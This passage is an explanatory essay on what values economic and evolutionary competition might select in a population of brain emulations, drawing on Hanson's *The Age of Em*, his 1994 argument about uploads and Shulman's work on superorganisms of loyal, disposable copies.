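# What values would economic competition select for in a population of brain emulations?

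## Brain emulation and Hanson's forecast of who would be copied

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but the proposal is to scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a program that processes signals in the same way. With a virtual or robotic body, such a program could talk, remember the person's past and hold a job. Most writing on emulations concerns whether an emulation would be conscious, or whether it would be the same person. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) asked what society would be like if emulations were cheap and had to work for a living.

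Hanson's forecast of who would be copied bears on human values because employers could copy emulated workers and would have no reason to copy everyone equally. If most workers are copies of a few people, most of the population will have those people's preferences and moral convictions, whether or not anyone intended it.

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will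 probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or say that it had none. By the same reasoning, a simulation could express whatever opinions its builder chose, while an emulation would begin with the scanned person's values, habits and blind spots.

### Copying, speeding up, saving and ending

An emulation is a program together with a record of the brain's current state, so whoever controls the file can handle it much like any other. Copying it onto blank hardware produces a second worker with the same memories, skills and temperament, and the two then have different experiences. Saving it preserves the worker's state at that moment, such as early on a good morning. More hardware makes it run faster, and Hanson assumes that the cost of running it is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The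 typical emulation in his forecast runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it experiences about a thousand years in one calendar year. Stopping the program without saving it ends that copy, though other copies may keep running.

The *original* is the biological person whose brain was scanned. A *clan* is all the copies descended from one original. A *spur* is a copy that does a short task and then ends or retires to a much slower speed.

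Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on Slate Star Codex, works through some consequences of copying emulations and changing their speed. A company with a thousand openings for programmers can hire one very good programmer and make a thousand copies. If a surgeon's work does not carry over from day to day, the hospital can save the surgeon's state after one night's sleep and start every shift from it. Alternatively, a main copy can take a holiday every day while a thousand spurs, split off each morning, do the work, each remembering a life of constant leisure. Running slowly makes retirement cheap. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which $10 invested at 1% will pay for indefinitely. The retiree then experiences about one week every twenty years.

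Many people would refuse some of these arrangements, and competition would select against them. An attitude to death could therefore spread through the whole population without anyone being persuaded of it. Hanson expects members of the large clans to regard the end of a spur as an afternoon they will not remember, not as a death. Alexander points out that it hardly matters whether they are right, because people who think this way will volunteer for such work and outcompete those who don't.

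### The technology in 2025 and 2026

To build an emulation, researchers need recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a model fitted to both. Wiring maps are the most advanced of the three. In September 2026, Google Research, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus and their collaborators released the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling it as "out of reach" for now. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution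 measures about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

Recording of neural activity lags behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect individual spikes. Max Schons, the report's project lead, notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover half of them for a few minutes. Modellers therefore have to guess a great deal. A 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain reproduced some of its feeding and grooming responses. But as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant. Also in 2024, a group at Fudan University ran 86 billion model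 neurons on a supercomputer at 1/120th of natural speed, with wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan.

Lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful model. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes a deliberately absurd model in which a trained network connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body. It walked very realistically, but its makers learned nothing about either animal from it. A better test compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. The journalist 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports on a digital fly from the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience that does somewhat better on this test. Its makers linked modelled neurons to each of 96 leg muscles. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain showed patterns like those in live flies, and stimulating the same neurons made it turn.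 This is progress, but only on one behaviour of one insect. Mineault, writing about the fly-brain demonstrations that spread online that September, said bluntly that nobody has uploaded a fly.

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though he allows that it could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades, but its estimate is hardly independent, because the article presents the 2025 report, which one of the institute's scientists co-wrote. Hanson guessed in 2016 that human emulation would arrive within roughly a century.

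Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulations would be generic, without any one person's memories or personality. The values of a generic emulation would depend on whose data went into it and what happened to it afterwards. Hanson's forecast begins at a later stage, when a scan captures an individual well enough to preserve their skills and work habits. Mapping at this resolution destroys the brain, so the first people copied would have to be already dead or willing to die. That would select for some values before any employer chose whom to copy.

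### The forecast

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that ordinary social science still applies. Under these assumptions, employers would copy the most productive workers, and competition among the copies would push wages down close to the cost of running them. He concludes that most ems would descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, about one in eight million people alive today. He compares these people with Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Each large clan, made up of the copies of one person, would go by a single name, such as "John", and would discriminate against rarer clans.

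Most ems in this world earn barely enough to exist and work hard for half or more of their waking hours, perhaps twelve hours a day. They do not go hungry or fall ill, because they mostly live and work in very comfortable virtual surroundings. Most of those running at any moment are spurs. Biological humans survive on the margins, comfortably retired on their investments, so the existing range of human values persists but loses most of its influence.

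Hanson predicts that ems will be more conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, honest and patient than people today. He also expects them to be workaholics, more law-abiding, more often religious and married, and less neurotic, sexual and averse to death. His full list of traits is long, and many of the adjectives in it ("beautiful", "clean", "recorded") describe circumstances more than character.

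Hanson gives different reasons for expecting these traits. He includes conscientiousness, grit, religion and marriage because he finds that productive people tend to have them. He attributes some of the trust, composure and obedience to law to age, since most ems would have a subjective age of fifty or more. He attributes respect for order, hierarchy and hard work largely to poverty, arguing that poor farming societies needed such values and that rising wealth has since let people drift back towards the leisure and tolerance of foragers. These differences affect how his forecast can be tested. Selection explains a trait only if the trait makes some people more worth copying than others. Age and poverty would affect any population in the same position, including copies of people chosen at random.

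Hanson expects young ems to be more defiant of rules and authority than people today, and older ems to be law-abiding. At work, he expects ems to resemble people who win and keep power: they flatter their bosses, but they also promote themselves and ask directly for what they want. He does not predict strong docility, meaning a readiness to obey an owner without resistance or reward. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), expects owners to copy the most robot-like people and keep them as slaves, and thinks that if they do, at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong.

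Alexander quotes Hanson as expecting at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the second figure as 5%. The book had a revised edition in 2018, which may explain the difference. In the post, Hanson then raises the figure to 80% and offers to bet at even odds. All these figures concern the usefulness of the entire book, which also covers subjects such as cooling pipes and swear words, so none of them is the probability that a thousand workaholics will found the population.

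The unconditional figures depend heavily on how other kinds of artificial intelligence develop. Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other AI software would be less than halfway to human ability, leaving a long period of strong demand for em labour. Alexander objected that surveys of AI researchers pointed to human-level systems in under fifty years, and that Hanson had dismissed them in favour of informal conversations with experts. Progress since 2016 has favoured Alexander's view. If other software can do the work more cheaply, there is little reason to copy human minds for wages. Hanson replies on his blog that his scenario would stay relevant even if working ems earned only 10% of world income. That may be so, but the forecast worth testing is the conditional one, about what happens to values if emulations compete for most of the work.

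### Three ways of failing to represent humanity

Hanson says almost all ems would stay near the range of human variation. He thinks brains are too complex to redesign usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks, so he expects weaker inclinations towards things like art, sex or parenting, but not the loss of any large human capacity. Even if he is right about every individual em, the population as a whole could look very unlike humanity, just as professional basketball players are all within the human range of height but are much taller on average than other people.

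A population is *representative* if it matches humanity in its average values, its range of values and the share of people holding each. It can match in some of these respects but not others. Suppose people are scored from 0 to 10 on how much they care about leisure, and humanity averages 5, with some people at every score and most near the middle. If ems average 2, their average is lower than humanity's. If every em scores 5, the average matches but the range does not. If four in ten ems score 0, four in ten score 10, and the rest are spread evenly between, both the average and the range match, but the moderate majority has become a small minority.

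Matching shares is the strictest of these tests, because a population with the right share at every point must also have the right average and range. It also matters most wherever decisions depend on numbers. Ems are harder to count than humans because spurs last for hours, retirees run very slowly, and bosses run faster than their staff. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly and that votes weighted by speed might be feasible. Weighting by speed would give the values of the fastest ems more influence than their headcount would.

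Sampling arithmetic suggests that even a small number of originals could represent humanity's values fairly well if they were chosen at random. If a lottery chose a thousand people and each founded a clan of equal size, the average on any value would typically differ from humanity's by about 3% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ), since the error shrinks with the square root of the number chosen. A view that 10% of people hold would usually appear in 9% to 11% of clans. Rare views would be represented less reliably, and one held by a single person in 10,000 would have only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing at all. Unequal clan sizes would add to the error. If fifty equally large clans supplied nearly all the copies, the typical error in the average would rise to about 14% of a standard deviation, which is still modest.

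Employers would not choose whom to copy at random. Hanson mentions a variation on his scenario with many more viable clans. That would restore many of the rare views, but it would not restore the original average if the same qualities still decided who got copied. How far the average moves depends on how strongly people's values correlate with whatever makes them worth copying.

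## Economic theory: how cheap copying selects for values

In the earliest version of the argument, whether a person is worth copying depends as much on their willingness to accept very little in return as on their skill. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. He called emulations "uploads" and based his argument on the choices of one contract lawyer.

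### One lawyer's decision

Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated lawyer. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with little besides her skills. Hanson assumes at first that she doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. She might then agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan and still be glad to exist. Hanson then allows that she may like the company of copies and dislike competing with them for work. These feelings would raise or lower the income at which she would agree, but there would still be some such income.

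As long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she will accept, she has a reason to make another copy. Every copy adds to the supply of legal work and pushes its price down, and lawyers with higher minimums stop copying themselves sooner. The price settles near the lowest that any capable upload will accept. By then, a large share of all lawyers are copies of that one upload, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their jobs, although there are more lawyers than before. This change in membership shifts the profession's average values.

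Hanson explains in a footnote that by the lowest wage he means the lowest pay per product, not per hour. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that running any emulated lawyer costs 10 a day and that there are five people to copy.

| Lawyer | Units of work per day | Lowest daily pay accepted | Lowest price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 1.3 | 13 | 10 |
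| E | 1 | 11 | 11 |

While a unit of work sells for more than 100, all five make copies. A stops when the price falls to 100, B at 60 and C at 30. D and E keep copying until it reaches 11, when E stops too. D's copies then push the price down to 10, where each of them earns 13 a day and clients have no reason to hire anyone else. E accepts lower pay than D but loses because D does more work per unit of pay. Ability alone is not enough either, since a lawyer with D's output and A's demands would have to charge 77 a unit and would lose to everyone except A.

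Selection therefore depends on the ratio of minimum pay to output, and whichever of the two varies more among the people available matters more. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback of his book, Hanson estimates that the best person in the world at a given task is four to five times as productive as the median person. If minimum pay varies more than that, say from the running cost up to twenty times as much, the winners will stand out mainly for their willingness to accept low pay. If most people would accept something near the running cost, productivity will be the main difference.

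People can be willing to work for the same low wage for very different reasons. One may love legal work, another may care little for possessions, and a third may think almost any life is better than none. The argument therefore supports a firmer prediction about the price of legal work than about the character of the people who end up doing it.

### Where wages stop falling

If A, B and C were the only candidates, the price would stop falling at 30, three times the running cost. Hanson calls this a *values limit*, where wages stop falling because almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making for less. At the lower *subsistence limit*, spending any less on a worker would cut its output so much that it could not afford even the reduced standard of living.

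D earns 3 a day more than the hardware costs. If D needs that money for rest that keeps output at 1.3 units a day, the rest is a running cost like any other. But if D merely enjoys spending it, an equally able rival who does without can charge 7.7 a unit and take over the trade. At that price, anyone who produces only one unit a day would earn less than the 10 it costs to run them and could not survive, whatever their values.

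Hanson admits that few people who would make productive uploads would now work for subsistence pay. If the mix of values stayed as it is, this reluctance would keep wages above subsistence. He expects that limit to fail because copying can change the mix much faster than births can. Even a group like the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century, would need a long time to dominate a population, since a few centuries span only about a dozen human generations. An upload needs no upbringing and can start work at once, so the number of uploads can grow as fast as factories build hardware and investors pay for it. A copy also begins with exactly its parent's attitudes, including the learned ones, whereas a hard-working couple may have idle children.

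The values of the few initial uploads willing to work for the least would soon dominate. After that, Hanson says, values could evolve only as fast as they drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. He expects plenty of drift, because a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest. His evidence is that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart. This is weak support for his conclusion that values would keep evolving very fast. Copies who develop different hobbies or opinions may still want the same pay for a day's work, and an employer who dislikes how a copy has changed can go back to a saved version.

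### Lenders who look for the winners

Investors could speed up the sorting by funding the copies most likely to succeed. Suppose a unit of legal work sells for 15, and a new copy needs a loan of 65 to start. D's copy earns 19.5 a day, keeps 13 and repays the loan in ten days. E's copy earns 15, keeps 11 and needs just over sixteen days. C's copy, which insists on 30, can never repay. If the price then falls to 11, D's copy can still repay a little each day, but E's can repay nothing.

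A lender who expects wages to fall will therefore look for people who want little and will learn to want less. Hanson expects investors to seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they have the best chance of repaying. Pliability is different from low demands, because someone with a fixed, modest idea of a decent life might be an excellent borrower at this year's wages but a bad one after wages fall.

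Hanson suggests that lenders might also refuse any upload whose fellow copy had purposely defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies as a unit. Either practice would favour originals whose copies honour debts, even those run up by other copies. The outcome would also depend on how well lenders judge reliability. If they mistook polish or confidence for it, they would fund the wrong people at first, though lenders who chose better would eventually have more money to lend.

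### Long-run return and the theory of evolved preferences

Because uploads can buy reproduction directly, Hanson expects selection to favour the values that bring a lineage the highest long-term financial return. He does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible or to make as many copies as possible. Investments here include new copies, new skills and even leisure. People who are reluctant to copy themselves fall behind. So, eventually, do people who copy themselves because they love the idea of having copies, since many of those copies are bad investments, though they become numerous for a while. Small differences in growth compound: if two clans start with equal wealth and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 8%, the faster-growing clan has about six times as much after a century. Hanson therefore expects uploads to give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves in productivity,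 though a clan that took weekends off would outcompete an ascetic one that burned out.

Hanson relied on economic theory for the general claim that selection shapes preferences. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a population whose size depends on its resources. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. People also give the welfare of each future generation the same weight as their own. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that they follow the "golden rule" of saving, setting aside the share of income that makes steady consumption across generations as high as possible. In this model, harsh environments select for people who like to work and to accumulate capital. This resembles Hanson's forecast less than it seems to, because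 the harsh environments in the model are thinly populated and an emulation city would be crowded.

Collins also notes that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires. Hanson could reply that human conditions have changed too fast for evolution to keep up, which is how he explains falling birth rates in Europe. Or the model may leave out something important, such as risks that strike everyone at once. Either way, the theory does not describe humans very well, and they are the only population available for checking it. But copying fits the model's assumptions better than human birth does, because the model ignores sexual reproduction.

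Sex matters here because a child is only half related to each parent. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a 1994 paper that Hanson lists among his references, derived a rate of impatience from this fact. Suppose a mother can either consume something now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds one generation later, at the age her mother is now. The daughter carries half her mother's genes, so the investment has to double before it serves those genes as well as immediate consumption would. Rogers's result can be written as

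*i* = −ln(*r*)/*T* + *ρ*

where *i* is the yearly interest rate, *r* the share of genes in common, *T* the length of a generation in years and *ρ* the rate of population growth. With *r* at one half, *T* at 28.9 years and no population growth, *i* comes to 2.4% a year, close to long-run interest rates.

For an exact copy, *r* is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the rate of impatience depends only on population growth. If the emulation population doubled every month, an investment would have to double every month to be worth making. But an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience that month as 83 years, so its rate of impatience would be only about 0.8% per subjective year.

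Neither percentage is very reliable. Robson and Szentes (2008) accept Rogers's basic approach, but their comment on his paper, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, showed that his interest rate does not follow from his premises. A woman of twenty and a woman of thirty who each save for a newborn daughter would need different interest rates to satisfy his condition. He also treats all offspring as equally valuable to their parents' genes, although a child who receives more resources is more likely to survive. In Robson and Szentes's example, the factor of two for half-relatedness remains, but the rate also depends on how consumption affects survival at different ages. Exact copying would therefore remove one evolutionary reason for impatience, but this does not settle how patient emulations would be overall.

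In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an online discussion list, Hanson (1997) went further. He drew on work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on which investors survive when wealth reproduces asexually. The survivors are as patient as possible, hold the most accurate beliefs and value wealth logarithmically, so each doubling matters as much as the last. Hanson foresaw a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". Bayesians are people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability.

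### Death, risk and children

This caution would apply to a lineage's fortunes, not to each copy's survival. Suppose a clan can send a copy on a venture that costs 10 and has a 5% chance of returning 400. Each copy will probably fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. But a clan that sends a thousand copies spends 10,000 and can expect about fifty successes, worth 20,000. Ems who see each failure as a death will refuse such ventures, and their clans will grow more slowly. The relaxed attitude that Hanson expects ems to have toward ending spurs would therefore spread in this case too.

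The same clan should refuse a bet with an equal chance of tripling its entire wealth or wiping it out. The average gain is 50%, but a clan that took the bet ten times in a row would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. Selection should therefore favour people who take risks with single copies but are careful with the whole clan. Few people today have needed to separate these two attitudes, so people's current appetite for risk may not reliably predict how their copies would behave.

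Hanson thought that the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. Early technology could probably not build a baby's brain or simulate a child's development. Even if it could, children would be a poor investment, because an adult copy can learn a new trade sooner and also offer a new point of view. But some people have never wanted children, and investors could copy them. The desire could then become rare among emulations without weakening in those who have it.

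### How much depends on the assumptions

In a passage quoted in Bryan Caplan's release-day post at Econlib, Hanson says his wage forecast assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. The effect on values also depends on copying being cheap and minds being hard to redesign.

In the 1994 argument, a few willing people per trade would be enough to lower wages. Hanson later estimated that with 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of hardware and utility costs. Even C, who asks for 30, is within that range. Wages could therefore fall most of the way to those costs without anyone having unusual values.

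In *Superintelligence 18*, a 2015 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant used a similar point against the idea that employers would select people eager to give them everything. This participant argued that what matters is whether someone would create copies knowing that the copies would earn low wages. If a large fraction of people would, employers need little selection to find them. If willingness follows a bell curve and half of all capable people would consent, choosing only among them raises average willingness by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 2.7 if one in a hundred would consent. Consent may well be common, given how comfortable Hanson expects low-wage emulations to be.

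However, this reply deals only with the willingness to accept low pay. Suppose all five lawyers would work for 10 a day. D would then have the lowest cost per unit, 7.7, solely because D produces the most. If D's extra output comes from raw talent, the trade will end up with whatever values D happens to have. If it comes from working longer hours and thinking about little except law, competition still selects for devotion to work, through output instead of pay. The reply therefore gives a reason to doubt that the population would be content with poverty, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would consist of workaholics.

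Another participant answered that people would consent to worse things than low pay. Some don't identify with their copies and would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what happened to the copies. Once low wages were normal, others facing starvation would accept extensive experiments on their own minds in return for little more than a promise that they would not be left in severe pain. That is plausible, but employers would gain from such consent only if the experiments raised output. People who readily agree to be copied may also make poor workers, because if they agree out of indifference to the copy, the copy that has to do the job will be just as selfish.

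Workers could keep wages up by agreeing not to undercut each other. If D's copies bargain together, they can charge just under E's price of 11 and earn nearly 14.3 a day instead of 13. In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson argues that successful clans would do this, because clans that could not coordinate would fail to recover what they spent on training and marketing. He estimates that the best clan at a task would be just over 3% more productive than the second best, enough for each member to take an extra twenty minutes of leisure a day. He considers that an underestimate, partly because the best few clans could probably also coordinate with each other to some extent. If D's and E's clans joined forces, they could charge almost 30. Such agreements would be fragile, since a copy facing deletion has good reason to undercut its clan, and any newcomer willing to work for 25 could break the agreement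 between the two clans.

Even a successful cartel would change pay more than it changed who was copied. D and E would still supply the whole trade, with more to spend on whatever they cared about besides work. In a 2006 email debate with Hanson, the bioethicist James Hughes saw "radical Social Darwinism" in a world that would eliminate the uploads who might want unions or minimum wage laws. Hanson replied that he was forecasting, not recommending. He argued that only drastic population control could keep wages high, and that preventing selection would also require severe limits on the number of copies of each individual. In the lawyer example, high wages alone would not prevent selection. With a legal minimum of 50 a day, D would still be the cheapest per unit and would win on ability alone.

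Hughes's objection implies that people who insist on good conditions will stop copying themselves early, so the most likely union organisers would be a shrinking minority before wages reach their lowest point. The assumption that workers will not organise across clans may therefore become more realistic as selection proceeds.

Copying also has to be cheap compared with finding and training someone new. Hanson's formula in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* adds up the cost of the hardware, each copy's share of the cost of training, and whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job to give the wage. Training that costs a million adds 1 to the wage if a million copies share it, and 10,000 if only a hundred do. The 1994 argument would therefore fit best in trades that employ many copies. In a small trade, it might not be worth training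 a rival, and the incumbent could keep a comfortable wage and some expensive tastes. Hanson also thought that large families of copies would do worse in creative work, where their similar thinking would handicap them, and better in trades like contract law, where clients value a standard product with a known reputation.

The mix of occupations would change too. In the passage Caplan reproduces, Hanson points out that employers today hire fewer lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers cost more. If a skilled em costs no more than any other, employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. The values of people suited to today's well-paid professions would gain influence, even if those people asked for little pay.

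Finally, the argument assumes that employers can choose minds but can't redesign them. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), Hanson limited his forecast to an early era in which each emulation is a black box, with no way to extract parts or merge copies. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Hanson's book in 2016, counted this among the book's most uncertain assumptions. If a technician could lower C's minimum from 30 to 10 without affecting output, employers would have less reason to seek people who already wanted little, and the workforce's values would depend on which alterations sold well. In 1994 Hanson considered cruder methods, such as drugs or even torture, tried repeatedly from the same saved state until something worked. He did not advocate them and suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary, but he thought someone would use them if they worked.

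### The first people scanned

The example so far assumes that all the lawyers start at the same time. In 1994 Hanson warned that the earliest uploads might beat later ones who were just as well qualified. This could happen if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, or if hardware was cheap enough to run the earliest uploads very fast. The earliest uploads would then have more experience, lower costs and a proven record before anyone else arrived, and billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Hanson concluded that delaying the technology would increase this inequality, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

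Suppose E is the first lawyer scanned. By the time D is scanned, E's copies have learned enough to produce 1.5 units of work a day and can charge as little as 7.3 a unit. D, as a beginner, must charge 10. With the same experience, D would produce 1.95 units a day and could charge 6.7. That saving of about 0.7 a unit will repay whoever funds D's scan and training only if D's copies can sell enough work. E's lead would therefore be short in a large trade but might last in a small one. Ageing would also erode the lead, since Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries. A clan could start again from a younger saved copy, but that copy would lack the later experience.

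With so few founders, how they were chosen matters a great deal. In his 2012 talk, Hanson expected firms to scan the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers. But firms can choose only among people who agree to a destructive scan, and he expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, with a lot to lose. Those who agree are likely to be unusually tolerant of risk, already dying, or convinced that the upload will be themselves. Hanson also thought that most early models would probably go mad or attempt suicide because of faults in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion. People horrified at putting versions of themselves through that would refuse to be scanned, however productive they were.

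This would also make the early clans somewhat less able. According to *Boost For Being Best*, the best of ten billion people at a task would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average. By the same reasoning, the best of 100,000 volunteers would be only about 4.4 standard deviations above average, even if volunteers were as able as everyone else.

Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen at death in the hope of later revival, if legal permission to experiment on their brains was easier to get. Firms would then not need to find living people willing to die, but cryonics patients are also an unusual group. They went to exceptional trouble to go on living, so they might not share the relaxed attitude to ending copies that Hanson expects to prevail. But many of them may have believed that a faithful copy would count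 as survival, which would make an emulation's life much easier to accept.

If scanning later became safe, firms could search the rest of humanity for better workers, who would replace the early volunteers wherever the gain exceeded the cost of scanning and training them. In other trades, most workers would still have the outlook of people who had agreed to a fatal scan, even if the job didn't require it.

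## Evolutionary theory: loyalty among copies and control over copying

In the economic argument, every copy is a separate person who wants a life worth living, and the question is what pay would provide one. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected competition to favour copies who would give up their lives whenever their group gained by it, and he called a group of such copies a *superorganism*. In a talk at Oxford the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to the social insects and to the cells of a body.

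If Shulman is right, loyalty to one's own copies would be one of the most common values in the population, though no human has yet had copies to be loyal to. Clans of loyal copies might also become strong enough to end the competition, and the values they held at that point could then last.

### What a clan gains from disposable copies

A hospital that starts every shift from the same saved state of a rested surgeon avoids tiredness. In Shulman's method, an employer saves an emulation's state at regular intervals to find the moment when it was working best, then starts a copy from that moment whenever a short job comes in. The employer deletes each copy when it finishes the job, to make room for another. This method would also avoid distraction and boredom.

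Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emulated lawyer produces 10 units an hour at her best and 6 on average, and works twelve hours a day. Her computer then produces 72 units a day. If a fresh copy takes over every hour, around the clock, the same computer produces 240. But each new copy has to learn the case first, and if that takes 42 minutes of every hour, the gain disappears. Shulman's solution is to save a copy that has already learned the case and start later copies from that saved version. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

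He expected even more from experiments, because their results accumulate. A clan could put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, test them, and make the best performer the template for the next round. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise output, and deleting the failures would free hardware for the next trial. Some discoveries would work on any mind, but others would work only on the person tested, which would give a clan that experimented on itself a lead that outsiders couldn't copy.

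Deletion would also help keep copies trustworthy. A clan can learn a saved emulation's loyalties by inspecting its software and by testing copies psychologically and in staged situations. If copies agree to be deleted after a limited period and replaced by fresh ones, changes in their loyalties have no time to build up. The clan then has any number of workers with the same known motives, who can cooperate without a court to enforce their agreements.

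### Why a copy would agree

A copy that wants to keep living will prefer to escape, and it may work badly while it looks for a way out. These methods would therefore work best in clans whose members accept deletion. Shulman thought several outlooks could lead someone to accept it.

One is a belief about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters, whether or not it preserves personal identity. This view supports the attitude Hanson expects large clans to have, that the end of a spur is only forgetting. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. But only one person leaves that machine, and nobody asked the philosophers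 whether someone survives through a copy who split off yesterday and has lived separately since.

Other people might accept deletion even though they believe it kills them. Shulman imagines a soldier who is willing to die for her country and might do so a hundred million times if other copies would take up her projects.

The two outlooks lead to the same behaviour, but they are very different values. Someone who thinks of deletion as forgetting gives up nothing and may be as selfish as anyone else, whereas the soldier ranks a cause above her life. Shulman's definition of a superorganism covers both. So evidence that competition favours disposable copies is not yet evidence that it favours devotion.

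Shulman gave a reason why the first outlook might lead to something like the second. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into B and C. Since she cares equally about both, her wishes are best served if B and C care equally about each other, so she has a reason to instil that concern in them. Without it, people with identical values can still be in conflict. A reader made this point in a comment on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply on his blog, saying that copies who all believe the individual is paramount will not make much of a superorganism, because each wants a different individual to survive.

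### How loyalty would spread

When wages barely cover running costs, even a small advantage is enough to displace rivals. If a loyal clan gets 20% more work out of each computer, it can pay up to 20% more in rent, and rivals who already spend everything on rent will lose their hardware. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily become the majority in an unregulated market.

Clans with stable shared aims would also find it easier to profit from their own improvements. If a clan's copies undercut each other, the clan could not recover what it spent on experiments or training. Patents might help, but the temptation to pirate would be enormous, because labour would make up so much of every firm's costs. A clan with stable shared aims could hold back from copying itself, in effect acting as a wage cartel whose members had no wish to cheat.

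A government could forbid disposable copies, but Shulman doubted that one country's ban would last, because an emulation economy might double within weeks. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. If the one that allows such copies doubles its output every four weeks and the one that bans them doubles every five, the first economy will be about six times as large as the second after a year. The second country might then have to drop its ban or submit to the first country's influence, and perhaps to its military force.

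Shulman illustrates such a conflict with two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of people who each want to live. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. If the people who want to live struck first, each would face a 90% chance of death, which they would consider a disaster. For the superorganisms, the loss would be no worse than the deletion and replacement they practise every day, as long as they could build new hardware. If their economy doubled every month, their population would recover in a little over three months.

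The example gives a good reason to worry about deterrence, but the problem may not depend on loyalty. Even selfish people would be just as hard to deter if they regarded a backup as survival and their backups were safe. An attacker reduced to a tenth of its strength for three months would also be an easy target for a third power. Two opposing superorganisms would each know that the other had little to fear from a war. In 1994, Hanson treated fearless soldiers as cheaper labour applied to fighting. He thought they revealed little about basic military questions, such as whether attack costs more than defence.

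### Contracts, scale and innovation

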